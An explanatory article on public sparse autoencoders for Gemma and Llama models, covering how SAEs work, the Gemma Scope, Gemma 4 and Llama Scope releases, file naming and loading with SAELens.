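# Public sparse autoencoders for Gemma and Llama models, and how Neuronpedia explains their features

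## What is a sparse autoencoder, and why download a trained one?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a language model as a short list of active units, called features, drawn from a dictionary of thousands or millions. Many features are active on text with an obvious common theme. For example, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), which announced a large public release, describes a feature that is active on phrases such as "Nigerian Prince" and "spot a scam".

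Several companies and universities have trained SAEs on open-weight models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download, and have published the results. Most of this work is on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama models. The website Neuronpedia shows published features along with text on which each one is active. Millions of these features also have a short explanation written by another language model.

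### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and assigns each token a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises that vector. The two smaller models in Google's Gemma 2 family have 26 and 42 layers. The numbers the model computes along the way are its activations. They change with the text, while the model's weights stay fixed after training.

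Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token separately. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write a layer as two additions, which in simplified form are:

x_mid = x + Attention(x, earlier tokens)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Attention and MLPs add to the token's vector without overwriting it, so at any depth the vector equals its starting value plus everything they have added so far. This running sum is called the residual stream, and later layers get their information about earlier ones through it.

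An SAE usually works on activations from one place in the model. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) uses three sites in each layer: the attention output, the MLP output, and the residual stream after the MLP has added to it. The version of the model also matters, because base and chat models have different weights and so produce somewhat different activations for the same sentence. A base model has only been pretrained, meaning it has learned to predict the next token in a huge body of text. A chat model is the same model after further training to follow instructions and converse. Google labels the two versions PT (pretrained) and IT (instruction-tuned).

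### Why single neurons are hard to read

The MLP contains a wide layer of neurons, each of which outputs one number per token. Interpreting a model one neuron at a time mostly works poorly. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The coordinates of the residual stream are no easier to interpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that nothing in the model's computation singles them out, so a concept may lie along any direction.

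The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) describes the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction rather than its own neuron. The directions then can't all be at right angles, and each neuron contributes to several of them. Superposition remains unproven for large models. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can arise without it, and that SAE-like methods can return interpretable features even when it is absent.

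Neurons may also be easier to interpret than their reputation suggests. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) tested how easily the texts that activate one unit can be told apart from those that activate another. On the strongest activations alone, neurons in Gemma 3 4B scored about as well as learned features. They scored worse than features when the test also included weaker activations, where neurons' unrelated meanings appear.

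### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE looks for the directions directly. In Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity*, an early demonstration, a layer of 512 neurons yielded more than 4,000 features. The network itself is two equations:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is the activation, a vector of n numbers. The encoder multiplies it by the matrix W_enc, adds the bias b_enc, and applies an activation function σ that sets most entries to zero. The result f(x) has M entries, one per feature, with M much larger than n. The decoder multiplies each feature's column of W_dec (its decoder direction) by that feature's value. It then adds the scaled columns and the bias b_dec to get x̂, the reconstruction of x.

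Training adjusts the matrices and biases to make this loss small:

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty S, weighted by λ, for activating many features or activating them strongly. For a dictionary of fixed size, a sparser description is usually less faithful. Training uses no human labels, so someone has to work out afterwards what each feature represents.

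A toy case with a two-dimensional activation and four features shows the arithmetic. Let the decoder directions be

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0.6, 0.8), d₃ = (−0.8, 0.6), d₄ = (0, −1)

and let them stand for citations, Korean text, HTTP requests and English dialogue. If the two coordinates are two neurons, the first neuron changes with citations, Korean and HTTP requests alike, so it is polysemantic. Let the encoder use the same four directions, with no biases. Each feature's input to σ is then the dot product of its direction with x.

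A token of Korean text gives x = 2d₂ = (1.2, 1.6), and the four dot products are 1.2, 2, 0 and −1.6. The simplest σ is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so f = (1.2, 2, 0, 0). The Korean feature has the right value, but the citation feature is also active, only because its direction overlaps with the Korean one. The reconstruction is 1.2d₁ + 2d₂ = (2.4, 1.6), with a squared error of 1.44. Setting every encoder bias to −1.2 would turn off the citation feature, but it would also reduce the Korean feature from 2 to 0.8, leaving the squared error at 1.44.

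### Four ways to enforce sparsity

Early SAEs used **ReLU with an L1 penalty**, which means S is the sum of the feature values. Counting the active features would be more direct, but a count has no useful gradient for training. L1 penalizes large values as well as numerous ones, so it makes active features too small, an effect researchers call shrinkage. Suppose only the Korean feature is active, with value f. The loss is (2 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 2 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.4 the feature settles at 1.8 instead of 2. Training can also halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction or the number of active features, by halving every feature value and doubling the length of every decoder direction. Developers usually prevent this by fixing the length of each decoder direction at one.

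*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024), a study from OpenAI, used **TopK** SAEs, which keep the k largest feature values for each token and set the rest to zero. This makes the sparsity penalty unnecessary and removes the shrinkage it causes. Features can still die, meaning that they stop being active altogether. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of features died. When the encoder and decoder started with matching weights and the loss included an extra term for dead features, 7% died in the largest SAE.

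**BatchTopK.** With a fixed k, a comma gets as many active features as a dense technical term. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) instead kept the largest n × k values across a batch of n tokens. Some tokens had a single active feature and others had more than 80. When the SAE is in use, a fixed threshold estimated from training batches replaces this selection, so that a token's features don't depend on the other tokens in the batch.

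**JumpReLU.** *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) gave every feature its own learned threshold. Values below the threshold become zero, values above it stay unchanged, and the penalty is the number of active features. A small change in a threshold usually has no effect on a given token, so ordinary training would get no signal for adjusting it. But the average loss over many tokens changes smoothly with the threshold, and the training procedure estimates the slope from tokens whose values fall in a narrow window around the threshold.

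The table shows the results of applying the four functions to a batch of three tokens in the toy case. L0 is the average number of active features per token. The last column is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the total squared error divided by the error from always guessing the average activation.

| Method | Korean text, x = (1.2, 1.6) | Korean text inside an HTTP request, x = (−1.2, 3.4) | Nearly empty token, x = (0.1, 0) | L0 | FVU |
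|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, before any penalty | f₁ = 1.2, f₂ = 2 | f₂ = 2, f₃ = 3 | f₁ = 0.1, f₂ = 0.06 | 2 | 17% |
| TopK, k = 1 | f₂ = 2 | f₃ = 3 | f₁ = 0.1 | 1 | 46% |
| BatchTopK, k = 1 | f₂ = 2 | f₂ = 2, f₃ = 3 | none | 1 | 0.1% |
| JumpReLU, threshold 1.5 | f₂ = 2 | f₂ = 2, f₃ = 3 | none | 1 | 0.1% |

TopK does badly here because the middle token needs two features and TopK keeps only one. The differences are much smaller at the values of k common in practice, 32 to 150. On Gemma 2 9B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found JumpReLU at least as faithful as TopK at equal sparsity and often slightly better, and human raters judged their features about equally interpretable. On Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues got a lower reconstruction error from BatchTopK than from JumpReLU, but JumpReLU did less damage to the model's predictions except in the sparsest setting. The activation function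 is probably not the most important consideration when choosing a download, because Barez and colleagues report that gains in sparsity and fidelity do not reliably lead to better results in use.

### Measuring an autoencoder

Four numbers, including width, L0 and FVU, describe most released SAEs. Width is M, the number of features, which is four in the toy case and ranges from about 16,000 to a million in the Gemma releases. L0 and FVU have the same meanings as in the table. With the older penalties, L0 is controlled only indirectly, through λ, which takes trial and error to tune. In *Gemma Scope 2*, the technical paper behind Google DeepMind's announcement, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) avoided this by penalising the squared distance from a target L0.

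The fourth number is the rise in the model's own loss, which many papers call delta LM loss. To measure it, a researcher runs the model with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the original activation and records how much worse the model predicts the next token. Lieberum and colleagues found roughly similar FVU at all three sites but a consistently larger rise in loss for residual-stream SAEs. They conjecture that one MLP or attention output is a small part of the residual stream, so even a large error in it barely matters, whereas an error in the stream itself affects everything downstream. A loss figure for an MLP SAE therefore can't be used to judge the quality of a residual-stream SAE.

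An SAE's score also depends on the baseline. Gao and colleagues spliced an SAE with 16 million features into OpenAI's GPT-4. It scored 98.2% on an older scale, where zero is the loss from deleting the activation entirely. But the spliced model predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Deleting the residual stream harms predictions so much that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. Perfect reconstruction isn't the goal either, because a wide enough SAE could reconstruct every activation by storing a separate direction for each one, without explaining any of them.

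### Transcoders and crosscoders

An SAE describes an activation but not the computation that produced it. Four relatives of the SAE go further:

- A **transcoder** predicts an MLP's output from its input through a sparse layer of features, so it stands in for the MLP. Dunefsky and colleagues showed that one transcoder feature's direct effect on a later one is its current value times a fixed number, which depends only on the weights. That makes chains of features easier to trace.
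- A **skip transcoder** adds a direct linear path, W_skip x, from input to output. In tests on a small model, *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) found that this improved the approximation of the MLP at no cost to interpretability scores.
- A **cross-layer transcoder** has features that take their input at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.
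- A **crosscoder** uses one shared set of features to reconstruct activations from several layers, or from two different models.

Some of what transcoders learn is already in the MLP. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found many features whose encoder and decoder both align with a single neuron. These features accounted for around half of all feature activity in late layers, and as much as 83% in Gemma 3 27B.

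### Why researchers share trained autoencoders

The first reason to download a trained SAE is that training one takes a lot of compute and storage. An SAE has roughly 2 × M × n weights, so a million features on activations of 4,000 numbers come to 8 billion weights, for one site in one layer. Lieberum and colleagues trained each SAE on activations from 4 to 16 billion tokens, and 8 billion tokens' worth from a single site and layer of Gemma 2 9B fill about 100 tebibytes. Their whole project stored about 20 pebibytes and used more than a fifth of the compute that went into training GPT-3. Running the model again to regenerate the activations would have cost at least ten times as much as storing them for weeks or months. For the successor project, Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes and trained more than 1 trillion parameters. Few university groups could work at that scale, but someone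 who downloads the weights needs none of the stored data.

The other reason to download a trained SAE is that it lets different groups compare results. According to Barez and colleagues, two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting points often share fewer than half their features. If two groups each trained their own, they might disagree about "the deception feature" simply because they were studying different vectors. With a public SAE, a layer and a feature number identify the same vector for everyone, so a second group can repeat a test exactly, and an explanation on Neuronpedia applies to the same feature everyone else is using. Sharing an SAE does not make its features the correct ones, and Barez and colleagues advise treating them as one valid approximate decomposition of a model's activations, since other decompositions may reconstruct the activations equally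 well.

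## Which sparse autoencoders exist for the Gemma models?

Google DeepMind has published two large suites of SAEs: Gemma Scope for Gemma 2 and Gemma Scope 2 for Gemma 3. A suite is a set of SAEs released together for many layers, sites, widths or sparsity settings. Gemma 3 has the best coverage, with SAEs for every layer of every model size, in both base and chat versions. Coverage of Gemma 4 is much less thorough. Its SAEs come from Decode Research, which runs Neuronpedia, and from independent developers.

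### Gemma Scope for Gemma 2

Google DeepMind (2024) announced the first Gemma Scope on July 31, 2024. It covers all three sites in every layer of the Gemma 2 2B and 9B base models. It covers only the residual stream at three layers for the 27B base model and the 9B chat model. Layer numbers start at 0 in both suites, so layer 12 is the thirteenth layer.

| Gemma 2 model | Width | Layers and sites | Training tokens per SAE |
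|---|---|---|---|
| 2B base | 16k | every layer, all three sites | 4 billion |
| 2B base | 65k | every layer, all three sites | 8 billion |
| 2B base | 32k, 131k, 262k, 524k | layer 12, residual stream | 8 billion |
| 2B base | 1M | layers 5, 12 and 19, residual stream | 16 billion |
| 9B base | 16k | every layer, all three sites | 4 billion |
| 9B base | 131k | every layer, all three sites | 8 billion |
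| 9B base | 32k, 65k, 262k, 524k | layer 20, residual stream | 8 billion |
| 9B base | 1M | layers 9, 20 and 31, residual stream | 16 billion |
| 27B base | 131k | layers 10, 22 and 34, residual stream | 8 billion |
| 9B chat | 16k | layers 9, 20 and 31, residual stream | 4 billion |
| 9B chat | 131k | layers 9, 20 and 31, residual stream | 8 billion |

The main release contains more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features in total, though many of the features probably overlap. Lieberum and colleagues trained several versions of each SAE with different penalty weights, for a total of more than 2,000 SAEs. These versions have no standard L0 values. One group of SAEs at layer 20 of the 9B model has an L0 of about 50, while Neuronpedia hosts a 1M-wide SAE for layer 12 of the 2B model with an L0 of 107. The suite also includes a set of transcoders for the 2B model. The suite's CC-BY-4.0 license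 allows reuse with attribution, but Google licenses the Gemma 2 models separately.

The extra widths at layer 12 of the 2B model and layer 20 of the 9B model are for studying how features change as an SAE gets wider. Each width is double the one before, from 16k to 524k, and the penalty weights match across widths. The 1M-wide SAEs don't belong in this comparison, because Lieberum and colleagues trained them with a different range of penalty weights.

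Attention SAEs describe the combined outputs of a layer's attention heads before the final matrix maps those outputs into the residual stream. A user therefore has to multiply the SAEs' decoder directions by that matrix before comparing them with those of a residual-stream SAE.

The SAEs also work better on some kinds of text than on others. Lieberum and colleagues replaced the model's activations with the SAEs' reconstructions while it processed different parts of the Pile, a public text collection. The model's loss rose least on formulaic mathematics problems and most on multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament, which they suspect is because the training text was mostly English. Running the SAEs and the model in 16-bit instead of 32-bit arithmetic had a negligible effect, which helps anyone who needs to fit several SAEs in memory.

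In November 2025, Neuronpedia added this suite's three layers of the 27B model and replaced many older explanations, including those for the 9B chat model, according to its *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*. Other researchers have added their own SAEs. *A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs* describes a set for every residual-stream layer of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 1B. Its developers trained them with compute left over from a research program and did not tune the settings aggressively.

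### What Gemma Scope 2 contains

McDougall and colleagues released Gemma Scope 2 on December 19, 2025, also under CC-BY-4.0. It covers all five sizes of Gemma 3 (270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B). Every layer has a basic set of SAEs and transcoders, and four layers in each model have a wider selection of them.

| Type | Model sizes | Layers | Widths | Target L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs at three sites | all five | every layer | 16k, 256k | 10, 100 |
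| SAEs at three sites | all five | four chosen layers | 16k, 64k, 256k, and 1M for the residual stream only | 10, 50, 150 |
| Transcoders, with and without a skip connection | all five | every layer | 16k, 256k | 10, 100 |
| Transcoders, with and without a skip connection | all five | four chosen layers | 16k, 64k, 256k | 10, 50, 150 |
| Crosscoders | all five | the four chosen layers together | 64k, 256k, 512k, 1M | 50, 150 |
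| Cross-layer transcoders, with and without skip connections | 270M, 1B | all layers together | 256k, 512k | 50, 150 |

The four chosen layers are about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through each model:

| Gemma 3 model | 270M | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen layers | 5, 9, 12, 15 | 7, 13, 17, 22 | 9, 17, 22, 29 | 12, 24, 31, 41 | 16, 31, 40, 53 |

Everything in the first of these two tables has a counterpart for the chat model of the same size. McDougall and colleagues made these counterparts by training the base-model versions further on chat data. In the first suite, only one chat model had any SAEs.

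Every layer has 12 SAEs and eight transcoders. The 12 SAEs cover each combination of three sites, two widths and two sparsity targets. The larger set has 30 SAEs and 18 transcoders at each of the four chosen layers. For one combination of width and L0 at these layers, McDougall and colleagues also released versions trained from different random starting points, which let researchers check whether a feature reappears in a second training run.

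The crosscoders work on the residual stream at the four chosen layers together. They are "weakly causal", meaning each feature gets its value from one layer and can help reconstruct only that layer and later ones. Without this restriction, a feature could use information from late in the model to reconstruct an earlier activation, which would mislead researchers studying how the model computes something.

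In January 2026, Neuronpedia hosted more than 64 million features from the ten Gemma 3 models, counting base and chat versions separately, but explanations for some of the models were still missing (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026, *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*).

### How the training changed

Both suites use JumpReLU and mostly the same training procedure. One of the five changes was Matryoshka training, which puts the more important features early in an SAE's list.

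The first was the sparsity penalty that aims for a target L0. In the original Gemma Scope, the penalty was λ × L0, so each additional active feature cost the same amount whether an SAE had 20 active features or 200. With a target T, the loss becomes:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (2 / T) (L0 − T)²

If the target L0 is 50, an SAE with an L0 of 50 has no penalty. At 40 it is too sparse and the penalty is 4λ, so training raises L0. At 100 the penalty is 100λ, the same as under the old rule, but the pressure to reduce L0 is stronger because one more active feature adds about 4λ instead of λ. McDougall and colleagues describe the two pressures as roughly equal at twice the target, but by their formula the new one is four times as strong. They also raised λ from zero over the first 50,000 training steps, compared with 10,000 in the first suite.

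The second change was an extra penalty on features that are active too often. The first suite contained a cluster of features with very high firing rates. A feature's firing rate is its contribution to L0, averaged over a batch of tokens, so the method JumpReLU already uses to train with an L0 penalty also works for penalizing the firing rates of individual features. With a strong version of the penalty, McDougall and colleagues eliminated every feature active on more than 10% of tokens.

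The third change, short end-to-end finetuning, applied to only a few selected SAEs and transcoders. Ordinary training treats all reconstruction errors of the same size alike, even though some do much more damage to the model's predictions than others. To correct for this, the developers compare the model's next-token probabilities with and without the SAE's reconstruction spliced in. A standard quantity called the KL divergence measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. The finetuning loss combines this divergence, K, with the usual squared error, E:

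L_finetune = (E + αβK) / (1 + β), where α = E / K

The actual formula adds a tiny number to K to avoid dividing by zero. α puts the two terms on the same scale. If E is 0.2 and K is 0.05, then α is 4 and αK is also 0.2. Training treats α as a constant, so it can't lower the loss by changing the ratio. The developers choose β, which sets how much the predictions matter relative to the reconstruction. Setting β to 0 gives ordinary training, and setting it to 1 makes the two count equally.

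The fourth change made multi-layer models affordable. A cross-layer transcoder's decoder has weights for every pair of an earlier and a later layer, so the number of weights grows with the square of the number of layers. Starting from random weights would have been slow, so McDougall and colleagues built the crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders from single-layer models that they had already trained. Their first attempt simply joined the single-layer models together, but this produced many near-duplicates, because the same concept often has a feature in several layers. The method they settled on has four steps:

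1. Start with the SAE for the earliest layer and take features from the beginning of its list, where Matryoshka training puts the more important ones.
2. For each feature taken, find the most similar features in later layers and cross them off. The similarity is the dot product between the earlier feature's decoder direction and the later feature's encoder direction.
3. Move to the next layer and take features from those that remain, again starting at the beginning of the list.
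4. Train the combined model. The target L0 starts high, at the total for all the chosen features, and falls to its final value over 50,000 steps.

McDougall and colleagues tracked how far one crosscoder's decoder directions moved during training. The directions ended fairly similar to their starting points, which suggests that single-layer features are a good first approximation to what a multi-layer model learns. The similarity could also mean only that training didn't move the directions far from where they began.

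### File names, and how to load an SAE

The weights are on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets. The path of each SAE gives its main settings. Neuronpedia lists this one for the 27B chat model:

`google/gemma-scope-2-27b-it/resid_post/layer_31_width_262k_l0_medium`

- `gemma-scope-2-27b-it` is the suite and the model, here the chat version (`pt` would be the base model).
- `resid_post` is the site, here the residual stream after the MLP. This folder holds only the four chosen layers. The folder with every layer is `resid_post_all`.
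- `layer_31` is the layer, halfway through the 27B model.
- `width_262k` is the number of features, 262,144. The technical paper calls the same width 256k, because it counts in units of 1,024. The widths 64k and 65k are also the same.
- `l0_medium` is the sparsity setting.

Transcoder names follow the same pattern. In `transcoder_all/layer_26_width_262k_l0_small_affine`, which Neuronpedia lists for the 4B chat model, `affine` means the transcoder has a skip connection.

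The sparsity labels are less straightforward, because Google's own descriptions of them differ slightly. Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, the page that accompanies the download for the 4B chat model, calls the top setting "large" and gives its range as 60 to 150. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* calls it "big" and gives 90 to 150. The targets in the technical paper fit both versions:

| Label | Range | Target at the four chosen layers | Target in the every-layer set |
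|---|---|---|---|
| small | 10–20 | 10 | 10 |
| medium | 30–60 | 50 | none |
| big or large | 60–150 or 90–150 | 150 | 100 |

"Big" can therefore mean different things in two folders for the same model. Medium versions exist for only some layers, according to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), which compared SAEs across the suite. The exact L0 for any SAE is in the `config.json` file next to its weights.

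The simplest way to load one is with SAELens, Decode's Python library for training and using SAEs. This code loads a medium SAE from the middle of the 4B chat model:

```python
from sae_lens import SAE

name = "layer_17_width_262k_l0_medium"
folder = "gemma-scope-2-4b-it-resid_post"
sae, config, sparsity = SAE.from_pretrained(release=folder, sae_id=name)
```

After that, `sae.encode(x)` turns an activation x into feature values, and `sae.decode(...)` turns feature values back into an activation. The user has to run Gemma separately to get x, which must come from the layer, site and model version that the SAE was trained on. The user doesn't need to rescale x first, because Google DeepMind built the scaling into the weights.

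Google's download page for the 4B chat model has two errors that could confuse a new user. Its example code tries to load layer 12 from the `resid_post` folder, but layer 12 is one of the chosen layers for the 12B model, not the 4B model, so the 4B version should be in `resid_post_all`. The page also describes a folder of cross-layer transcoders, which exist only for the 270M and 1B models.

Neuronpedia uses shorter names that leave out the sparsity setting. It calls the SAE in the first example `31-gemmascope-2-res-262k`. Feature 78329 in that SAE has the explanation "levels of impact, difficulty, value", but feature 78329 in the small or big SAE for the same layer and width is a different vector. Anyone who wants to use a Neuronpedia feature in code needs the full path, which appears on the feature's page under "Configuration".

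Names from the first suite look different. In `gemma-scope-2b-pt-res/layer_12/width_1m/average_l0_107`, the last part is a measured L0 instead of a label. The `2b` is the model's size, so this SAE belongs to the first Gemma Scope, even though its name starts with `gemma-scope-2`.

### Which one to start with

For most purposes, such as finding features connected with some behavior, steering the model, or interpreting a direction found by other means, Google DeepMind recommends a residual-stream SAE from one of the four chosen layers, with a width of 262k and medium L0. Google's download page also recommends medium L0, but with a width of either 64k or 256k. Google presents both recommendations as starting points and suggests that the best choice may depend on the task.

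The recommended SAE is available only at the four chosen layers. Someone who needs layer 20 of the 4B model, for example, has to choose between widths of 16k and 262k and between small and big L0. If the exact layer isn't important, layer 17 or 22 with medium L0 is probably better.

Circuit tracing, by contrast, needs transcoders for every layer, because it follows a computation from feature to feature through the model. Google DeepMind recommends the versions with skip connections, which it found strictly better and which approximated the MLP's output more closely at the same L0. In a test on one prompt with the 1B chat model, McDougall and colleagues also found that fewer features accounted for the same share of the influence on the model's output. Wider transcoders give a more detailed picture but can make tracing require a lot of compute, especially in the larger models, so Google DeepMind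 suggests that users may prefer a width of 16k over 262k.

### Gemma 4

Google DeepMind has lowered the priority of basic research on SAEs, and Gemma Scope 2 was still its newest suite in the list of releases on Neuronpedia in October 2026. The Gemma 4 SAEs in that list are by David Chanin, who develops SAELens at Decode. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, announced them on June 9, 2026, as part of a group of 14 SAEs for Gemma, Qwen and Olmo models. There are three for Gemma 4, all residual-stream SAEs with Matryoshka training:

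| Gemma 4 model | Layer | Width |
|---|---|---|
| 31B | 30 | 131k |
| E4B | 21 | 65k |
| E2B | 17 | 65k |

Each covers one layer near the middle of its model. That may be enough to look for features related to a topic or to try steering, but it isn't enough to see how a feature arises from earlier layers or what later layers do with it. The model names on Neuronpedia lack the `it` ending, so these SAEs are apparently for the base models. As of November 9, 2026, no headline on Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, mentions a newer set of Gemma SAEs.

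The Gemma 4 pages on Neuronpedia also draw on much less text. For the 31B model, Neuronpedia searched for examples of each feature in 16,384 passages of 128 tokens, or about 2 million tokens. For the Gemma 3 27B chat model, it used 238,145 passages of 512 tokens, or about 122 million tokens. A rare feature may never activate in so little text. Feature 131024 of the 31B SAE has no recorded activations and no explanation, even though Lin and Chanin say the release has explanations throughout. The feature could be dead, or it could represent something that doesn't occur in those 2 million tokens.

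Independent developers have covered more layers. In *gemma-loupe*, rhizomatous released TopK SAEs for all 35 text layers of Gemma 4 E2B. Each SAE has 49,152 features, of which 100 are active per token. For every feature, the release includes the 20 examples that activate it most strongly in a sample of 10 million tokens. Each SAE was trained on 1 billion tokens of English text, a quarter of the amount used for the smallest SAEs in the first Gemma Scope. The SAEs don't cover the parts of the model that process images and sound.

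Kruger's *60 Layers of Interpretability* releases TopK SAEs for all 60 layers of the 31B model, each with 43,008 features, of which 64 are active per token. Claude and GPT-4o each wrote explanations for 50 features per layer. That covers 3,000 of about 2.6 million, so users will have to interpret nearly all the features themselves.

The *Gemma-4-E2B SAE Atlas* is a set of JumpReLU SAEs for the chat version of E2B. Its layer 8 SAE explains about 97% of the variance in the activations, but it uses an average of 1,151 active features per token (its L0). Each activation in that model has only 1,536 numbers, so this description is hardly shorter than the original. The highest L0 target for any SAE in Gemma Scope 2 is 150. L0 is worth checking as well as reconstruction quality before using one of these independent releases.

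## Which sparse autoencoders exist for Llama and other open-weight models?

The most complete SAE suite for a Llama model is Llama Scope, which covers every layer of the Llama 3.1 8B base model. For the 8B and 70B chat models, the company Goodfire and individual researchers have released SAEs at only some layers. Alibaba's Qwen models have more SAEs, but these are also mainly for base versions.

### Llama Scope

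He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, released 256 SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B in October 2024. The suite comes from OpenMOSS, a research team at Fudan University in Shanghai. The model has 32 layers, and each layer has eight SAEs, with two widths at each of four positions. Each position has a letter code:

- **R** is the residual stream after the MLP.
- **A** is the attention output.
- **M** is the MLP output.
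- **TC** is a transcoder. A quarter of the 256 are therefore transcoders, not SAEs in the strict sense.

A full name looks like `L15R-8x-TopK`, which is often shortened to L15R-8x. It means layer 15, residual stream, and eight times as many features as the activation has numbers. Each Llama 3.1 8B activation has 4,096 numbers, so 8x is 32,768 features and 32x is 131,072. Layer numbers start at 0, as in the Gemma suites. Neuronpedia calls L15R-8x `15-llamascope-res-32k`.

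Llama Scope starts from TopK with k = 50 and changes how it ranks features. Ordinary TopK ranks them by value, which matches the size of their contributions to the reconstruction only if every decoder direction has the same length. The developers let the lengths vary during training, so they ranked each feature by its value times the length of its decoder direction, which is the size of its contribution. Suppose k is 1, and one feature has a value of 3 and a direction of length 0.5, while another has a value of 2 and a direction of length 1. Ordinary TopK keeps the first, even though it contributes a vector of length 1.5 and the second contributes one of length 2. Llama Scope's version keeps the second. After training, the developers rescaled every direction to length 1, so in the downloaded SAEs a feature's value is the size of its contribution.

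With k fixed at 50 throughout training, some features did not become active until halfway through. He and colleagues therefore began with 4,096 active features per token and reduced the number to 50 over the first 10% of training. Dead features were rarely a problem after that, so the team left out the extra loss term that OpenAI had used to revive them. They considered it acceptable for about 10% of an SAE's features to be inactive over a sample of 100,000 tokens, since some of those would just be very rare.

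The last change, made after training, replaces the TopK rule with a fixed threshold that leaves 50 features active on average. In use, a Llama Scope SAE is therefore a JumpReLU SAE, and a feature no longer turns off merely because 50 others are stronger. Running the SAE as a plain TopK SAE will give a somewhat different set of active features.

### How well the Llama Scope autoencoders reconstruct activations

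For comparison, He and colleagues trained older-style SAEs, with ReLU and an L1 penalty, on the residual stream at layers 7, 15 and 23. Their TopK version cut L0 from around 150 to 50 with equal or better reconstruction. The SAEs at these layers explain roughly 65% to 75% of the variance. The formula divides the error by the squared length of the activation instead of its variance around the average, which makes the score look better, so these percentages are not directly comparable with the FVU figures for other suites.

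Splicing the L15R-32x reconstruction into the base model raises its loss by 0.162, which means the probability it assigns to the correct next token falls by about 15% on geometric average. The increase in loss is larger for the layer 23 SAEs, at about 0.3 or more. At every position and layer, wider SAEs reconstruct better at the same L0.

He and colleagues report that residual-stream SAEs generally do better than those at other positions on both reconstruction and loss. This conflicts with Lieberum and colleagues' finding that residual-stream SAEs raised Gemma 2's loss the most. He and colleagues conjecture that a single attention or MLP output carries only a small part of some features, which adds noise to training. That could explain the poorer reconstruction at those positions, but not why replacing such a small contribution would harm the predictions more. The ranking of positions may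 therefore depend on the model or on details of training.

He and colleagues also had GPT-4o describe 768 features and rate how consistent each one's strongest examples were. The ratings did not differ significantly between the TopK and ReLU versions. In a manual check of some of the features, about 10% were uninterpretable. Both checks covered only strong activations, so they reveal little about what the features do when weakly active.

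The training documents came from SlimPajama, a public collection of web pages, code, books and papers, and were at most 1,024 tokens long. On 166 documents of 8,192 tokens, the error over the last 1,024 tokens was 12% higher than on the training data, and L0 rose from 50 to 55. This is a modest decline in performance for text eight times as long. He and colleagues also saw little decline on the model's chat version, except at the last layer.

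OpenMOSS's download page, *Llama-Scope*, lists the license as Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use. In February 2025, the same team released SAEs for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained to reason step by step. Neuronpedia's *deepseek-r1-distill-llama-8b* page lists these as residual-stream SAEs with 32k features. Some were trained only on mathematical reasoning text, and others on a mix of that text and SlimPajama.

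### Goodfire's autoencoders for Llama chat models

Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, released one SAE for each of two Llama chat models in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* (January 10, 2025). The 8B SAE is for layer 19 and has an L0 of 91. The 70B SAE is for layer 50 and has an L0 of 121. Goodfire started from a ReLU recipe that Anthropic published in April 2024.

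The 70B SAE appears to have 65,536 features. Its weights file is 4.3 GB, the size of an encoder and decoder of that width (2 × 8,192 × 65,536 numbers of 4 bytes each), and Neuronpedia has a page for feature 65,498. A width of 65,536 is only eight times the length of the activation, the same ratio as in Llama Scope's narrower SAEs. In Goodfire's experience, SAEs that are narrower and sparser than usual work better for steering.

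Goodfire trained both SAEs on the chat models' activations on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations between people and chatbots. Its *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* describes features that cover a surprisingly broad range for an SAE trained only on chats, with clusters on biomedicine, physics, programming and cognitive biases. In a map of the features, those for formatting tokens and for text repeated in every conversation, such as the model's knowledge cutoff date, lie apart from the rest. Goodfire suggests that the SAE and the model may have memorized this repeated text. It also says the limited dataset is one reason the SAE captures only a fraction of what the model computes.

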